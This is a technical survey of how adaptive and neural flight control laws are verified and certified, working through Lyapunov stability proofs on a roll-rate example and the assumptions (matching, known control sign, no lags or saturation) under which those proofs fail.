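# Verifying adaptive and neural flight control laws: proofs, computed certificates, simulation and certification studies

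## Adaptive and neural flight controllers, and what a certifier must be shown

A flight control law is the rule by which an aircraft's computer turns measured flight data and the pilot's commands into commands to the control surfaces, chiefly the ailerons, elevators and rudder. Engineers conventionally write and analyse the complete rule on the ground, then leave it unchanged. Adaptive control laws change their own parameters during flight in response to measured error. Designers hope this will keep an aircraft controllable after wing damage or an actuator failure. Neural controllers compute the surface commands with a neural network, a function whose many numerical weights are set by a training procedure rather than by an engineer.

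Engineers have used mathematical proofs of stability, certificates that a computer searches for and checks, large simulation campaigns, and automated searches for failures to show that adaptive and neural flight control laws are safe. Nguyen reported in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (2018) that no adaptive flight control software had been certified for commercial airspace. In *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (2024), Konatala, Müller and colleagues knew of none that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified. *Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), a study for the FAA, lists military uses of adaptive control, including Boeing's Joint Direct Attack Munition, a guided bomb.

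### Feedback, state, trim and stability

A control law works by feedback. Sensors measure what the aircraft is doing, the law compares the measurement with what the pilot asked for, and actuators move the control surfaces. The aircraft responds, and the sensors measure again. Engineers call the aircraft with its actuators and sensors the plant. The plant and the control law, connected so that each acts on the other, form the closed loop.

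The state of a system is the list of numbers that describes its motion at one instant. For an aircraft, these include speed, attitude angles and rotation rates. A trim point is a steady flight condition in which forces and moments balance, such as level cruise at a given speed and height. Stability, loosely, is the tendency of the closed loop to return to its trim point after a disturbance. A gain is a multiplier inside the control law. With a gain of 2, a roll-rate error of one degree per second produces two degrees of aileron. A higher gain gives a larger correction for the same error, but because sensors and actuators take time to act, a gain that is too high can make the aircraft overshoot and oscillate.

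Control theorists measure stability in several mathematical ways, but the US rules for large airplanes use none of them. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that the rules are instead written in terms of behavior a test pilot can observe. After a disturbance, the airplane must return to within a set percentage of its trim speed, and its short oscillations in pitch must be heavily damped. Anyone who offers a certifier a theorem therefore has to translate it into these terms.

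### Three kinds of controller

In a fixed law the gains are constants. One set of constants rarely suits a whole flight, since the same aileron deflection has far more effect at high speed than at low. Designers therefore often use gain scheduling: they work out gains for many speeds and heights and store them in a table, and the computer looks up the right entry as conditions change. Wilkinson and colleagues class this as non-adaptive because the gains vary only among values that were chosen and analysed beforehand. They left it out of their analysis because standard software assurance methods can already deal with it.

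A neural network that engineers train beforehand and then freeze is also a fixed function in flight, so the same inputs always give the same output. It differs from other fixed functions in how it is made and how much anyone can learn by reading it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe an example from a fuel gauge, rather than a controller, developed by the firms Goodrich and Barron Associates. The conventional gauge used a large table that engineers had filled in from a detailed model of the tanks. The firms trained a network on data from the same kind of model and froze it, and it needed far less computing capacity than the table. But a network can behave unexpectedly between tested points, while straight-line interpolation leaves little room for surprises between table entries. The firms therefore had to supply a separate mathematical argument that the network's curve stayed within bounds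 between the points they had tested. They also needed test data independent of the training data, and training data that captured everything the gauge was supposed to do. Inspecting the weights would not have helped with any of this, because no weight corresponds to a requirement.

An adaptive control law, unlike a fixed one, changes its parameters or weights in flight. A common design is model reference adaptive control (MRAC), in which the computer runs a small model of how the aircraft should respond and adjusts the control law to reduce the difference between the model's response and the aircraft's. Some designs adjust the gains directly, while others estimate the aircraft's aerodynamic coefficients and calculate gains from the estimates. In both cases, the gains in use when a gust hits depend on what the aircraft flew through earlier, so nobody can predict the response without knowing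 that history.

An adaptive law can be entirely deterministic, in that the same history always produces the same gains. The difficulty comes from the large number of possible histories, not from randomness.

A control law is adaptive if it keeps learning in flight, whatever technology it uses. The law that Konatala and colleagues flew on a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet, uses reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its decisions by trial and feedback. It contains no neural network. At each time step it refits a simple linear model of the aircraft to the latest measurements and uses that model to work out the next small movement of the control surfaces. This makes it adaptive, and a neural network whose weights kept changing after take-off would be adaptive too. A network whose weights are fixed before flight has more in common with a gain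 table.

### A roll-rate example

A single equation is enough to show most of what the various methods do. Let p be the roll rate in degrees per second and δ the aileron deflection in degrees. Then

p′ = a p + b δ

where p′ is the rate at which p changes. The number b is the strength of the aileron. Here b = 3, so that each degree of aileron adds three degrees per second of roll rate every second. The number a describes what the air does to a roll that is already under way. In ordinary flight the descending wing meets the air at a steeper angle and gains lift, which opposes the roll, and a is negative: nominally −1 per second. Close to the stall a steeper angle loses lift, so the air can feed the roll instead of resisting it, and damage to the wing might do something similar. Suppose then that a may be as high as +1, and that the control law has no direct way to measure it.

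The state of this plant is one number, p, and its trim point is p = 0 with the aileron centred. The simplest feedback law for holding it there is δ = −k p, where k is the gain. In a fixed law, k is a constant or is looked up in a table by airspeed. A frozen neural controller replaces the straight line −k p with a trained curve N(p). In an adaptive law, k changes over time according to its own equation, driven by measured error. The closed loop then has two state variables, p and k, instead of one, which causes much of the difficulty in verifying adaptive laws.

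The equation leaves out nearly everything else about an aircraft, including yaw and sideslip, actuator lag, sensor noise, wing bending and the pilot.

### What the civil rules ask

Three documents frame the certification of flight controls on large US civil airplanes.

The regulation 14 CFR 25.1309 requires more severe failure conditions to be less probable. As worded in the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it requires that a catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane, be "extremely improbable" and not result from any single failure. The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), puts "extremely improbable" at about one in a billion per flight hour or less.

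ARP4754 is guidance from SAE International, an engineering standards body, on developing an aircraft and its systems in a way that reveals mistakes. The current revision is *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023). The guidance covers checking that the requirements are right and that the design meets them. Its use is voluntary, and the FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous revision as one acceptable method among others.

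DO-178C, from the standards body RTCA, covers the software. Developers write requirements, derive tests from them, and then check how much of the code the tests have exercised. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that this process shows that the code meets the requirements, but assumes that work on the wider system has already made them correct and complete.

The probability figures fit an adaptive law awkwardly because the FAA guidance separates failures from errors. A broken actuator is a failure, and engineers can estimate how often actuators break. A mistake in a requirement or a design is an error, which may cause a failure but does not count as one. An adaptation rule that drives k the wrong way in turbulence looks much more like an error, since every component is working as intended and there is no obvious failure rate. For errors, the guidance calls for exhaustive testing if the system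 is simple enough. If nobody can list all the states or run all the tests, it calls for development assurance, the disciplined process described in ARP4754 and DO-178C, with more rigour where the consequences are worse.

All three documents assume that correct behaviour "can be specified, predicted, and verified prior to operation", as Wilkinson and colleagues put it. A gain-scheduled law satisfies this assumption. A frozen network is predictable, at least in principle, since anyone can compute its output for any input, but its correct behaviour is harder to specify because much of what it should do exists only as training data. An adaptive law fits the assumption least well. Its parameters can take infinitely many values even within a narrow permitted range, so testing every value is impossible. A tester may not even be able to write down the expected result of a test, because the right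 answer depends on what the law has learned by then.

### Verification and validation

In ARP4754, validation means checking that the requirements are the right ones, and verification means checking that the finished design meets them. For example, a requirement on the roll-rate plant might be that, after any command, p shall settle to within one degree per second of the commanded value in two seconds, for every a between −1 and +1. Showing that a given control law meets this requirement is verification. Validation covers whether two seconds is quick enough for a pilot near the ground and whether damage could push a to +2.

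Control researchers often use "verification" and "validation" differently. Konatala and colleagues use "verification" for checking the law against its design goals in simulation, and "validation" for flying it. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader who mixes them up may take a successful flight test as a sign that the requirements were complete. Completeness is a real worry for adaptive laws. Nguyen lists what a full set of requirements would have to cover, including gusts, structural load limits, sensor glitches, computing delays and the pilot's reactions, and thinks the correctness and completeness that DO-178C calls for may be hard to reach. A mathematical proof, however good, provides only verification, because it takes the requirement and the range of *a* as given.

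### Three questions to put to every method

Claims that a control law "is stable" or "has been verified" are hard to compare without knowing what each claim is about. A reader can distinguish most of them by asking three questions.

1. **Which model does the result speak about?** It may be the one-line roll equation, a linear model of the whole aircraft, a nonlinear simulation with actuators and delays, or the airplane itself.
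2. **Which property does it show?** "The roll rate stays finite" is a much weaker statement than "the roll rate returns to zero", and neither says that p stays below 30 degrees per second on the way, which may be what the structure or the pilot needs.
3. **Which set of cases does it cover?** A result may hold for one value of a or for all values between −1 and +1, for an a that stays constant or for one that jumps when the wing is hit, for small disturbances or for large ones. The FAA requires flight controls to go on responding appropriately with the airplane in any attitude, and that is a far larger set than the neighbourhood of one trim point.

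A proof usually covers a wide range of cases. It can cover every value of a in an interval and every starting roll rate at once, which no number of test runs can do. But the model has to be simple enough to reason about.

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, given its model. A sound method may still fail to pass a safe system, and many often do, because they replace quantities that are hard to compute with pessimistic bounds. The guarantee also applies only to the model. If a sound method passes a control law for the roll equation, the result does not cover an airplane whose aileron responds a tenth of a second late.

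Simulation campaigns and flight tests are not sound in this sense. Nguyen writes that simulations may find problems but can never prove that there are none. Simulations can, however, include the actuators, delays and awkward aerodynamics that proofs tend to leave out.

Konatala and colleagues saw no established analytical way to judge the quality of an adaptive law, so in the Citation trials they used increasingly realistic tests: a desktop simulation, the same simulation with the controller in its final computer code, a real-time version with hardware in the loop, the actual aircraft on the ground, and flight. They wrote fifteen design specifications and report checking eleven. They did not check rejection of turbulence and wind, the speed and overshoot of the response, handling qualities, or tolerance of an engine failure, although they had built the law for fault tolerance. To simulate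 damage in flight, they lowered the flaps and landing gear, which alters the aerodynamics considerably but in ways that engineers already know well. The flights provide evidence about a real airplane, which no theorem can, but only for the configurations and conditions flown.

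## Lyapunov proofs for adaptive control laws

Most stability proofs for adaptive control laws use Lyapunov's direct method, which shows that a closed loop is stable without solving its equations of motion. The engineer looks for a function V of the state, called a Lyapunov function, that is zero at the trim point and positive everywhere else. If V′, the rate at which V changes as the state moves, is never positive, V cannot rise, so a closed loop that starts near the trim point stays near it. If V′ is negative everywhere except at the trim point, the state also converges to the trim point. These conclusions hold for every starting state if V also grows without limit in all directions.

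The roll-rate plant with a fixed gain of 2/3 is an easy first case. With no pilot command, p′ = (a − 2)p. With V = p²/2, V′ = (a − 2)p², which is at most −p² for any a between −1 and +1. This bound holds for every starting roll rate, even if a changes within that range during the flight.

So a fixed gain keeps this plant stable, but the steady roll rate still depends on a. If the pilot's command r enters as δ = −(2/3)p + r, the roll rate settles at 3r/(2 − a). A pilot who asks for 10 degrees per second gets 10 when a = −1 and 30 when a = +1. Adaptation is meant to remove that difference.

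### Deriving the adaptive law

To apply MRAC to this plant, the designer first chooses a reference model:

p_m′ = −3p_m + 3r

Its roll rate p_m settles at r with a time constant of a third of a second. The control law is δ = −kp + r, which turns the plant into p′ = (a − 3k)p + 3r. This matches the reference model for exactly one gain, k* = (a + 3)/3, which is 2/3 when a = −1 and 4/3 when a = +1. The computer does not know a, so it cannot calculate k*. It can calculate the error e = p − p_m, and subtracting the two equations gives

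e′ = −3e − 3(k − k*)p

There is still no rule for changing k. The proof itself supplies one. Take a V that counts both the tracking error and the error in the gain:

V = e²/2 + (3/2γ)(k − k*)²

where γ is a positive number of the designer's choosing. If a is constant, so is k*, and

V′ = −3e² − 3(k − k*)ep + (3/γ)(k − k*)k′

The second term can have either sign, and it contains the unknown k*. But if the computer adapts the gain by k′ = γep, the third term cancels the second, leaving V′ = −3e². The rule uses only e and p, which the computer has. A larger γ makes the gain adapt faster.

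*Adaptive Systems with Closed-loop Reference Models* (Gibson, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2012) gives the same argument for an aircraft model with many states. The argument then has to assume that some fixed set of gains would make the plant behave exactly like the reference model, a matching condition that the one-state roll plant always satisfies.

### What V′ = −3e² proves

V never rises, so e and k stay bounded, and the starting value of V limits how large e can get. Suppose the gain k is 2/3 when damage moves a from −1 to +1, so that k* jumps to 4/3. With γ = 10 and no tracking error at that moment, V starts at 0.067. Since e²/2 never exceeds V, the roll rate stays within 0.37 degrees per second of the reference model from then on, provided nothing else disturbs the aircraft.

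Showing that e goes to zero takes another step, because V′ is zero whenever e is zero, whatever the gain. By Barbalat's lemma, a quantity tends to zero if its integral over all future time is finite and its rate of change is bounded. Here the integral of 3e² cannot exceed the starting value of V. The command r is bounded, so p_m, p and e′ are bounded too, and so is the rate of change of e². Hence e tends to zero, though the lemma doesn't give a rate of convergence.

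The gain k need not reach k*, because adaptation stops when the error dies away, whatever value k has by then. Suppose a = +1, k starts at 2/3, the pilot commands nothing and a gust leaves the aircraft rolling at 1 degree per second. With γ = 10, the roll dies away and k stops at 2.19. After a gust a tenth as strong, k stops at 0.71. The ideal value k* is 1.33 in both cases.

The gain converges only if the motion keeps supplying information, a condition called persistent excitation. *Convergence Properties of Adaptive Systems and the Definition of Exponential Stability* (Jenkins, Annaswamy and colleagues, 2018) shows that a steady non-zero command is enough in the one-state case. It also proves that MRAC is not exponentially stable in the large, even when the reference model's motion is persistently exciting, which corrects a common overstatement about the speed of convergence. Exponential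 stability in the large would mean that the errors shrink by a given fraction within a fixed time, however large they are at the start. In the roll-rate case, a gain k that starts far too high keeps p close to zero. This makes the product ep small, so k comes down more slowly the higher it starts.

The type of stability matters when there are disturbances. Jenkins and colleagues explain that an exponentially stable system under a bounded disturbance ends up within a distance of its equilibrium proportional to the size of the disturbance. MRAC's weaker stability does not guarantee that the errors stay bounded.

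### A disturbance, and a gain that drifts

If p′ also includes an unknown disturbance d, with |d| ≤ D, the same calculation gives V′ = −3e² + ed, which is certain to be negative only when |e| exceeds D/3. When |e| is smaller than D/3, V may rise. The error is small there, so the rise has to come from the gain.

Under a constant disturbance, the gain can keep growing even as the tracking error shrinks. Suppose a disturbance, perhaps from a bent flap, adds 3 degrees per second of roll rate every second, with a = +1, γ = 10 and no pilot command. Then p_m = 0, so e = p and k′ = 10p², which is never negative. Starting from 2/3, k passes 7 after about ten seconds and reaches about 48 after an hour. By then the roll rate has shrunk to 0.02 degrees per second, so someone watching only the tracking error would think the controller was improving. The roll equation is still stable at a gain of 48, but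 an aircraft with actuator lag may well be unstable.

Designers have several ways to fix this. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) lists normalisation, projection, dead zones and composite adaptation among the modifications that followed the basic method. A dead zone, for example, switches adaptation off while the error is small enough that a disturbance alone could cause it.

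### Projection, and the bound it gives

Projection keeps the parameters inside a preset set. *Projection Operator in Adaptive Systems* (Lavretsky, Gibson and Annaswamy, 2011) analyses a smooth version with an inner and an outer limit. Inside the inner limit, the adaptive law is unchanged. Between the two limits, the computer removes a growing share of any change that would push the parameters outward, and at the outer limit it removes all of it. *Safety-Critical Adaptive Control with Nonlinear Reference Model Systems* (2019) gives a simple form for a single gain, in which the computer multiplies any increase near the upper limit by a factor that falls steadily to zero.

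Lavretsky and colleagues prove that parameters that start inside the outer limit never leave it, and that projection never increases V′. To see the second result for k, suppose k is close to its upper limit and k* is below k. Stopping k from rising then only keeps it from moving further from k*. The argument works only if k* lies within the inner limit, so the designer must know in advance roughly how large a gain the aircraft could need.

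Let K be the outer limit, so that |k| ≤ K. Then k and k* differ by at most 2K, and the gain's share of V is at most 6K²/γ. If V is above D²/18 + 6K²/γ, the error's share must be above D²/18. That means |e| is above D/3, so V is falling. A V that starts below this level therefore never rises past it, and since e²/2 ≤ V,

|e| ≤ √(D²/9 + 12K²/γ)

With D = 3, K = 5 and γ = 10, this comes to about 5.6 degrees per second. A fixed law with the ideal gain would settle to within D/3, or 1 degree per second. Nearly all of the 5.6 comes from the second term, which allows for the largest gain error the limits permit, occurring at the worst possible moment.

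A certifier could use the bound of 5.6 degrees per second on the difference between the aircraft's roll rate and the reference model's. Suppose the structure can take a roll rate of 30 degrees per second. If the computer limits the pilot's command to 24, the reference model stays within 24 and the aircraft within 29.6, for every constant a that the gain limits cover and every disturbance up to 3. The bound is too loose to prove that the aircraft stays within 1 degree per second of the reference model, though the real closed loop may well meet that requirement.

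The designer can shrink the bound by narrowing the range allowed for k or by raising γ. K = 5 allows for an a as high as 12, far beyond the range assumed for this aircraft. Confining k to between 2/3 and 4/3 reduces the bound to about 1.1, ignoring the small margin between the inner and outer limits, but the proof then no longer applies if damage pushes a to +2. Raising γ from 10 to 1,000 has almost the same effect on the bound, and seems to have no drawback only because the roll equation contains no delay or sensor noise.

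### Sigma modification

Another remedy, the sigma modification, adds a leak term to the adaptive law, so that k′ = γep − σk, where σ is a small positive number. The term continually pulls the gain back towards zero, which prevents unlimited drift without the designer having to choose a limit K. *Nonlinear Analysis for Wing Rock System with Adaptive Control* (Li, Ignatyev and colleagues, 2022) uses it in a law that suppresses wing rock, a self-sustaining roll oscillation at high angles of attack.

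But zero is usually the wrong gain, and the leak pulls k toward it even when nothing disturbs the aircraft. With a = +1, the roll plant needs a gain above 1/3 to be stable. In calm flight the leak takes k below 1/3, p starts to grow, and adaptation pushes k up again. With γ = 10 and σ = 1, the closed loop settles at k = 1/3 and a steady roll of 0.18 degrees per second, or about eleven degrees of bank a minute if nobody corrects it. The leak gives a bound that holds under disturbances, but it loses the perfect convergence of the original proof.

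### Neural adaptive laws

So far the unknown part of the aircraft has been a single number. Near the stall it is more likely to be a curve f(p) of unknown shape, added to p′. A neural adaptive law is designed to cancel this curve with a network whose output is w₁φ₁(p) + … + w_Nφ_N(p). The φs are fixed curves, such as bumps centred at different roll rates, and the computer adjusts the weights w in flight. It subtracts the network's output from the command of a simpler control law, an arrangement called neural augmentation.

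The proof assumes that some ideal set of weights would reproduce the unknown curve to within an approximation error ε. Each weight gets its own term in V and its own adaptation rule, wᵢ′ = γeφᵢ(p), and the same cancellation happens for each weight. This leaves V′ = −3e² + eε, where ε takes the place of d, so V is certain to fall only while |e| is greater than a third of the largest |ε|. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reaches the same kind of condition for a general tracking error.

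Control theorists call the resulting property uniform ultimate boundedness. From any permitted starting state, the error eventually falls below the same fixed bound and stays there. The time this takes may depend on the size of the initial error, but not on when the motion begins. The error need not go to zero, and the weights need not approach their ideal values. As with a single gain, the weights can drift unless projection or a leak keeps them bounded, so the full result also requires one of these.

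More weights make ε smaller but do not necessarily improve the guarantee. Suppose the roll-rate law has twenty weights in addition to k, each limited to 5 as k is, and disturbance and approximation error together amount to 3. The formula above then has twenty-one terms of 12K²/γ instead of one, and the bound rises from 5.6 to about 25 degrees per second.

That also creates a problem for the assumption about ε. A network approximates a curve only over a limited range, so *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* (2026) assumes the approximation error is bounded on a compact set (a closed, bounded region of states). The proof must show that the aircraft never leaves this region, using a bound on ε that holds only inside it. The argument is not circular if the region is large enough, but with a tracking error bound of 25, the network would have to fit the curve at roll rates 25 degrees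 per second beyond any in the reference model's motion.

Deep networks are harder to handle because the weights in their inner layers do not simply multiply fixed curves. The usual approach, which *Adaptive Control as an Information Gradient Flow* describes, replaces the φs with the network's sensitivity to each weight and treats the error in this linear approximation as another bounded disturbance. *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks* (2025) adapts a single selected layer to recover from faults, and proves ultimate boundedness assuming that a constant ideal weight exists for that layer. This assumption is standard, as the paper says, but nobody can check it for a particular damaged wing. *LyLA-Therm* (2025) deliberately adds randomness to the update to try a wider range of weights, which makes the guarantee probabilistic.

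### Bounds that someone can compute

A certifier would want to know how large the error can be and for how long. With projection, the roll-rate proof can answer both. A little rearrangement of V′ gives

V′ ≤ −3V + D²/6 + 18K²/γ

so V decays exponentially towards the level found earlier. If a gust throws the aircraft 20 degrees per second away from the reference model, the error is back within 5.7 two seconds later. *Robust Adaptive Lyapunov-Based MPC for Nonlinear Systems with Experimental Validation* (2026) proves a bound of exactly this shape for the attitude of a quadcopter, with constants that depend on the controller's parameters. It adds that the states never cross their limits if they start inside them.

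The constants can get much worse as the number of states grows. Gibson and colleagues derive an explicit decay rate for any number of states, but it contains a factor that is 1 for one state and at least 15,625 for four. With an ordinary reference model as fast as the one above, going from one state to four increases the guaranteed time constant from a third of a second to nearly an hour and a half. An engineer could calculate the rate numerically for a particular aircraft, and the result would usually be far better than the general formula gives. The paper's remedy is to let the reference model move towards the aircraft, which makes e decay faster. Part of that improvement comes from the reference model moving, though, and the paper gives a separate, looser bound on the aircraft's distance from the original reference model.

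Some recent theorems contain a bound that cannot be calculated from the design's assumptions alone. In *Boundary-layer control with unstructured uncertainties with application to adaptive autopilots*, Li, Liu and Baldi (2026) aim to control aircraft, ground vehicles and boats with one adaptive law. They tested it in software simulation with ArduPlane, the fixed-wing part of an open-source autopilot. They prove that the error enters, in finite time, a region whose size depends on limits on the vehicle's inertia, damping and disturbances. The method treats these limits as unknown, which makes it attractive for a general-purpose autopilot, but a certifier would have to obtain them from another source to calculate the region's size.

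*Robust Adaptive MPC in the Presence of Nonlinear Time-Varying Uncertainties* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives numerical error bounds for a linear model of an F-16's pitching motion. The controller uses L1 adaptive control, repeatedly comparing the measured state with a prediction and estimating the disturbances from the difference. It passes the estimate through a low-pass filter before cancelling it with the control surfaces, so that rapid changes in the estimate do not reach the surfaces. The error bound is the sum of what remains uncancelled because of the filter, what the surfaces cannot cancel at all, and a small allowance for the estimation step. The bound requires known limits on the disturbances. Tao, Zhao and colleagues knew these limits because they chose the disturbances themselves.

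For the F-16 model, the flight path angle stays within 0.40 degrees of its undisturbed value, the pitch rate within 1.28 degrees per second and the angle of attack within 0.11 degrees. The angle of attack may not exceed 4 degrees, so the planning part of the controller uses a limit of 3.89 degrees. This is close to what a certifier would want. But the model leaves out the actuators, and Tao and colleagues took two of the limits used in the calculation, on flight path angle and pitch rate, from simulations. The theorem also requires a new disturbance estimate every ten-millionth of a second, and their simulation used a step a thousand times longer. The errors stayed within the bounds in that run, but the proof does not cover a step that long.

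## What the stability proofs assume

The Lyapunov proof for the roll-rate plant is short because its assumptions exclude most of the difficulties. It assumes that the aileron can cancel the unknown term, that the designer knows the sign of the aileron's effect on roll rate, and that a is constant. It also assumes that the aileron reaches any commanded deflection instantly and that the gain changes continuously. If any of these assumptions fails, V′ = −3e² no longer follows, and the closed loop may or may not be stable. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use a = +1 and γ = 10.

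### Uncertainty that the controls can cancel

Adaptation could work on the roll plant because the aileron acts in the same equation as the unknown a, so some aileron deflection can cancel whatever roll acceleration the term ap produces. Suppose damage to the fin also changes how strongly the aircraft turns its nose into the wind. That change appears in the yaw equation, where the aileron has little effect, so no value of k removes it. There is then no k* to put into V, and V′ keeps a term that the adaptation rule cannot cancel. A designer can treat this term as a disturbance if it stays small, but if it grows with the motion, it can outweigh −3e².

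Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, describe the matching condition as somewhat stronger than controllability, the property that the controls can steer the state anywhere. A controllable plant may therefore fall outside the proof. They add that many practical problems violate the matching condition, and that many violate the assumption that sensors measure every state. Proofs for laws that use fewer measurements require other information, including the number of states in the plant. These proofs also assume that the rest of the motion dies away whenever the controller holds the measured output at zero. Controlling height with the elevator usually violates this assumption, because a tail-controlled aircraft sinks slightly before it climbs.

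### The direction of the controls

The rule k′ = γep raises k when e and p have the same sign, because it assumes that more opposing aileron slows the roll. At high speed a flexible wing can twist so much that the aileron rolls the aircraft the wrong way, an effect called control reversal. To represent this, let b = −3. With no pilot command, p′ = (1 + 3k)p and k′ = 10p², so increases in the roll rate and the gain each make the other grow faster. If k starts at 2/3 and p at 1 degree per second, both go to infinity in 0.22 seconds. A fixed gain of 2/3 would also be unstable, but the roll rate would not quite double in that time.

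Newer adaptive laws often keep this premise. *Adaptive Neural Control with Desired Approximation* (Sun and Zou, 2025) assumes a known sign. *Adaptive Control for Systems with Time-Varying Parameters* (Chen and Astolfi) also requires that the sign never change and that the control's effectiveness stay away from zero. An aileron that has lost some effectiveness is easier to handle, because a second adaptive gain on the pilot's command can compensate for the loss.

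### Constant parameters

If a varies during the flight, so does k*, and V′ gains a term:

V′ = −3e² − (k − k*)a′/γ

The new term can have either sign. If projection keeps k and k* between −5 and 5, they differ by at most 10, so the term is at most |a′| when γ = 10. Suppose a stall raises a from −1 to +1 over two seconds, so that a′ = 1. V is guaranteed to fall only while |e| is above 0.58 degrees per second.

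A single sudden change is easier to handle because V jumps once and the proof then applies again from the new value. Repeated changes cause more difficulty, since each may raise V before the previous rise has decayed.

### Unmodelled dynamics

The roll equation has the aileron responding instantly. Suppose instead that the command passes through two lags of 50 milliseconds each, one from a smoothing filter and one from the actuator. With a constant gain k, the closed loop has the characteristic polynomial

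0.0025s³ + 0.0975s² + 0.9s + (3k − 1)

By the Routh test on these coefficients, every motion dies away if and only if k > 1/3 and 0.0975 × 0.9 > 0.0025 × (3k − 1). The second condition gives k < 12.03. Any constant gain above about 12 is therefore unstable, whereas without the lags every gain above 1/3 was stable.

If k starts at 0 and e at 10 degrees per second, V starts at 50.3. Since V cannot rise, (3/20)(k − 4/3)² can never exceed 50.3, which allows k to reach about 19.6, well into the unstable range. This is only an upper bound, so finding the value k actually reaches takes a separate calculation. With no pilot command and the reference model at rest, k rises to 18.6 in the lag-free equations and stops there. With the lags included, k passes 12 after about 12 milliseconds, when the aileron has moved only about one degree. Since k′ = 10p² is never negative, k cannot come back down, and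 the aircraft rolls from side to side with growing amplitude.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) gave the best-known example of this problem in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. Under a constant command, a small sinusoidal disturbance made the adapted gains drift until dynamics left out of the design destabilised the closed loop. This happened at every disturbance frequency they tried, and they argued that a smaller disturbance would only delay the instability.

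### Unlimited control surfaces

In the example with lags, the computer is commanding 120 degrees of aileron when k passes 12. If the aileron stops at 20 degrees, p′ = p + 3δ can never be lower than p − 60, so no control law, whether fixed, adaptive or neural, can stop the roll rate from increasing once it exceeds 60 degrees per second. If the aileron starts centred and has the two lags, this limit drops to about 54 degrees per second, because the roll speeds up while the aileron is still moving.

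A proof of recovery from every starting state cannot hold for this aircraft. *Connections Between Adaptive Control and Optimization in Machine Learning* (2019) makes the general point that both limits on states and inputs and unmodelled dynamics lead to guarantees that are not global.

The stop also disrupts adaptation at roll rates from which the aircraft can recover. Suppose the aircraft is rolling at 30 degrees per second, with k = 0, no lags and no pilot command. The aileron reaches its stop almost at once and ends the roll in 0.69 seconds. While the aileron is at its stop, the remaining error keeps raising k, although a higher gain cannot move the aileron any further. By the time the roll has stopped, k is about 2,450, compared with a Lyapunov bound of 56 for the same start.

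### Continuous time

A flight computer updates its commands at intervals, and this alone can cause instability at high gain. If the computer updates the aileron 20 times a second and holds it still in between, the roll plant is unstable at any constant gain above 13.3, even without the lags.

The adaptation rule also has to run in discrete steps. In the earlier example, k starts at 0, the roll rate is 10 degrees per second and the reference model is at rest. At 50 updates a second, the simplest version of the rule adds 0.02 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 20 to k in the first step, so k already exceeds 19.6, the continuous-time proof's upper bound for the whole flight.

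### A network that fits only part of the range

The proofs for neural adaptive laws can be circular. They rely on a bound on ε that holds only while the roll rate stays within some range, and they use the same bound to show that the roll rate stays within that range. Sun and Zou observe that many published proofs assume a suitable region exists without giving its size.

*Neural Network Adaptive Control with Long Short-Term Memory* (2023) shows how to set up the argument properly. The designer first chooses the region where the approximation holds, then subtracts the largest motion of the reference model to get the set of allowed tracking errors. The error must start inside this set. Suppose it later leaves, and consider the first moment it reaches the edge. The approximation held until then, so the bound on V did too. If that bound keeps the error strictly inside the set, the error cannot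 have reached the edge, which is a contradiction.

The roll-rate law with twenty extra weights had an error bound of about 25 degrees per second, and its reference model stays within 24. If the network can fit the curve up to 60 degrees per second, that leaves a margin of 36 for the error, and the proof works for any initial error up to 1. If the fit holds only up to 40, the margin is 16, which is smaller than the error bound, and the proof fails. Widening the region where the network fits the curve does not always help because, as Sun and Zou point out, the approximation error may grow with it.

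*Memory Augmented Neural Network Adaptive Controllers* (2019) raises the feedback gain until the whole transient fits inside the region. This completes the proof, but a real actuator limits the gain, as the two lags did. *LyLA-Therm* states a gain condition equivalent to requiring that the set of permitted starting states contain the actual one. The guarantee is weaker under random disturbances. In *Lyapunov-Based Deep Neural Networks for Adaptive Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems* (2024), the state stays in the required region only with a stated probability.

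Sun and Zou avoid the difficulty by feeding the network the desired trajectory instead of the measured state. The designer knows the range of the desired trajectory before the flight, so the network's inputs stay within the range it has to fit. But the unknown curve's effect on the aircraft still depends on the actual roll rate. Their proof therefore needs a known bound on how much the curve can differ between the desired and actual states, and enough feedback to overcome that difference.

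### Persistent excitation and exponential stability

For the roll plant, k converges to k* only if p is persistently exciting, meaning that there are positive numbers T and α such that the integral of p² over every interval of length T is at least α. Steady flight with the stick centred does not meet this condition, because p is zero. With several gains, the measured signals must also vary in enough independent ways to distinguish the gains from one another.

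In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Karl Johan Åström argued that a constant command can determine only one parameter, while their controller adjusted two, so disturbances could push the pair along a line of equally good values. He said a large enough sinusoidal command at a low enough frequency would determine both. Where such commands can't be relied on, he suggested that the controller monitor the excitation and, when there is too little, add test signals or switch adaptation off. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that excitation helps, but warned that the controller may still tolerate only extremely small modelling errors.

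Jenkins and colleagues identify a further difficulty. The excitation condition applies to the aircraft's motion, which depends on the starting gain as well as the command that engineers choose. For any bounded set of starting states, some values of T and α satisfy the condition, but no single pair does so for every such set.

They conclude that MRAC under such a command is at best uniformly asymptotically stable in the large. The errors go to zero from every starting state, but how long this takes depends on their initial size. To rule out exponential stability in the large, they construct a region of errors that extends to infinity. A state that starts in this region cannot leave it, and its speed there never exceeds a fixed limit, so the further out it starts, the longer it takes to halve its distance from equilibrium.

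In the simulations, the time for the error to fall to 5% of its starting value rose from 5.4 to 8.2 as the initial gain error went from 2 to 8. With the closed-loop reference model that improves tracking, the time rose from 3.7 to 12.7. The effect is stronger on the roll plant at higher gains. Under a constant command of 1 degree per second, k takes about 16 seconds to fall from 20 to 10, and about 61 seconds to fall from 40 to 20.

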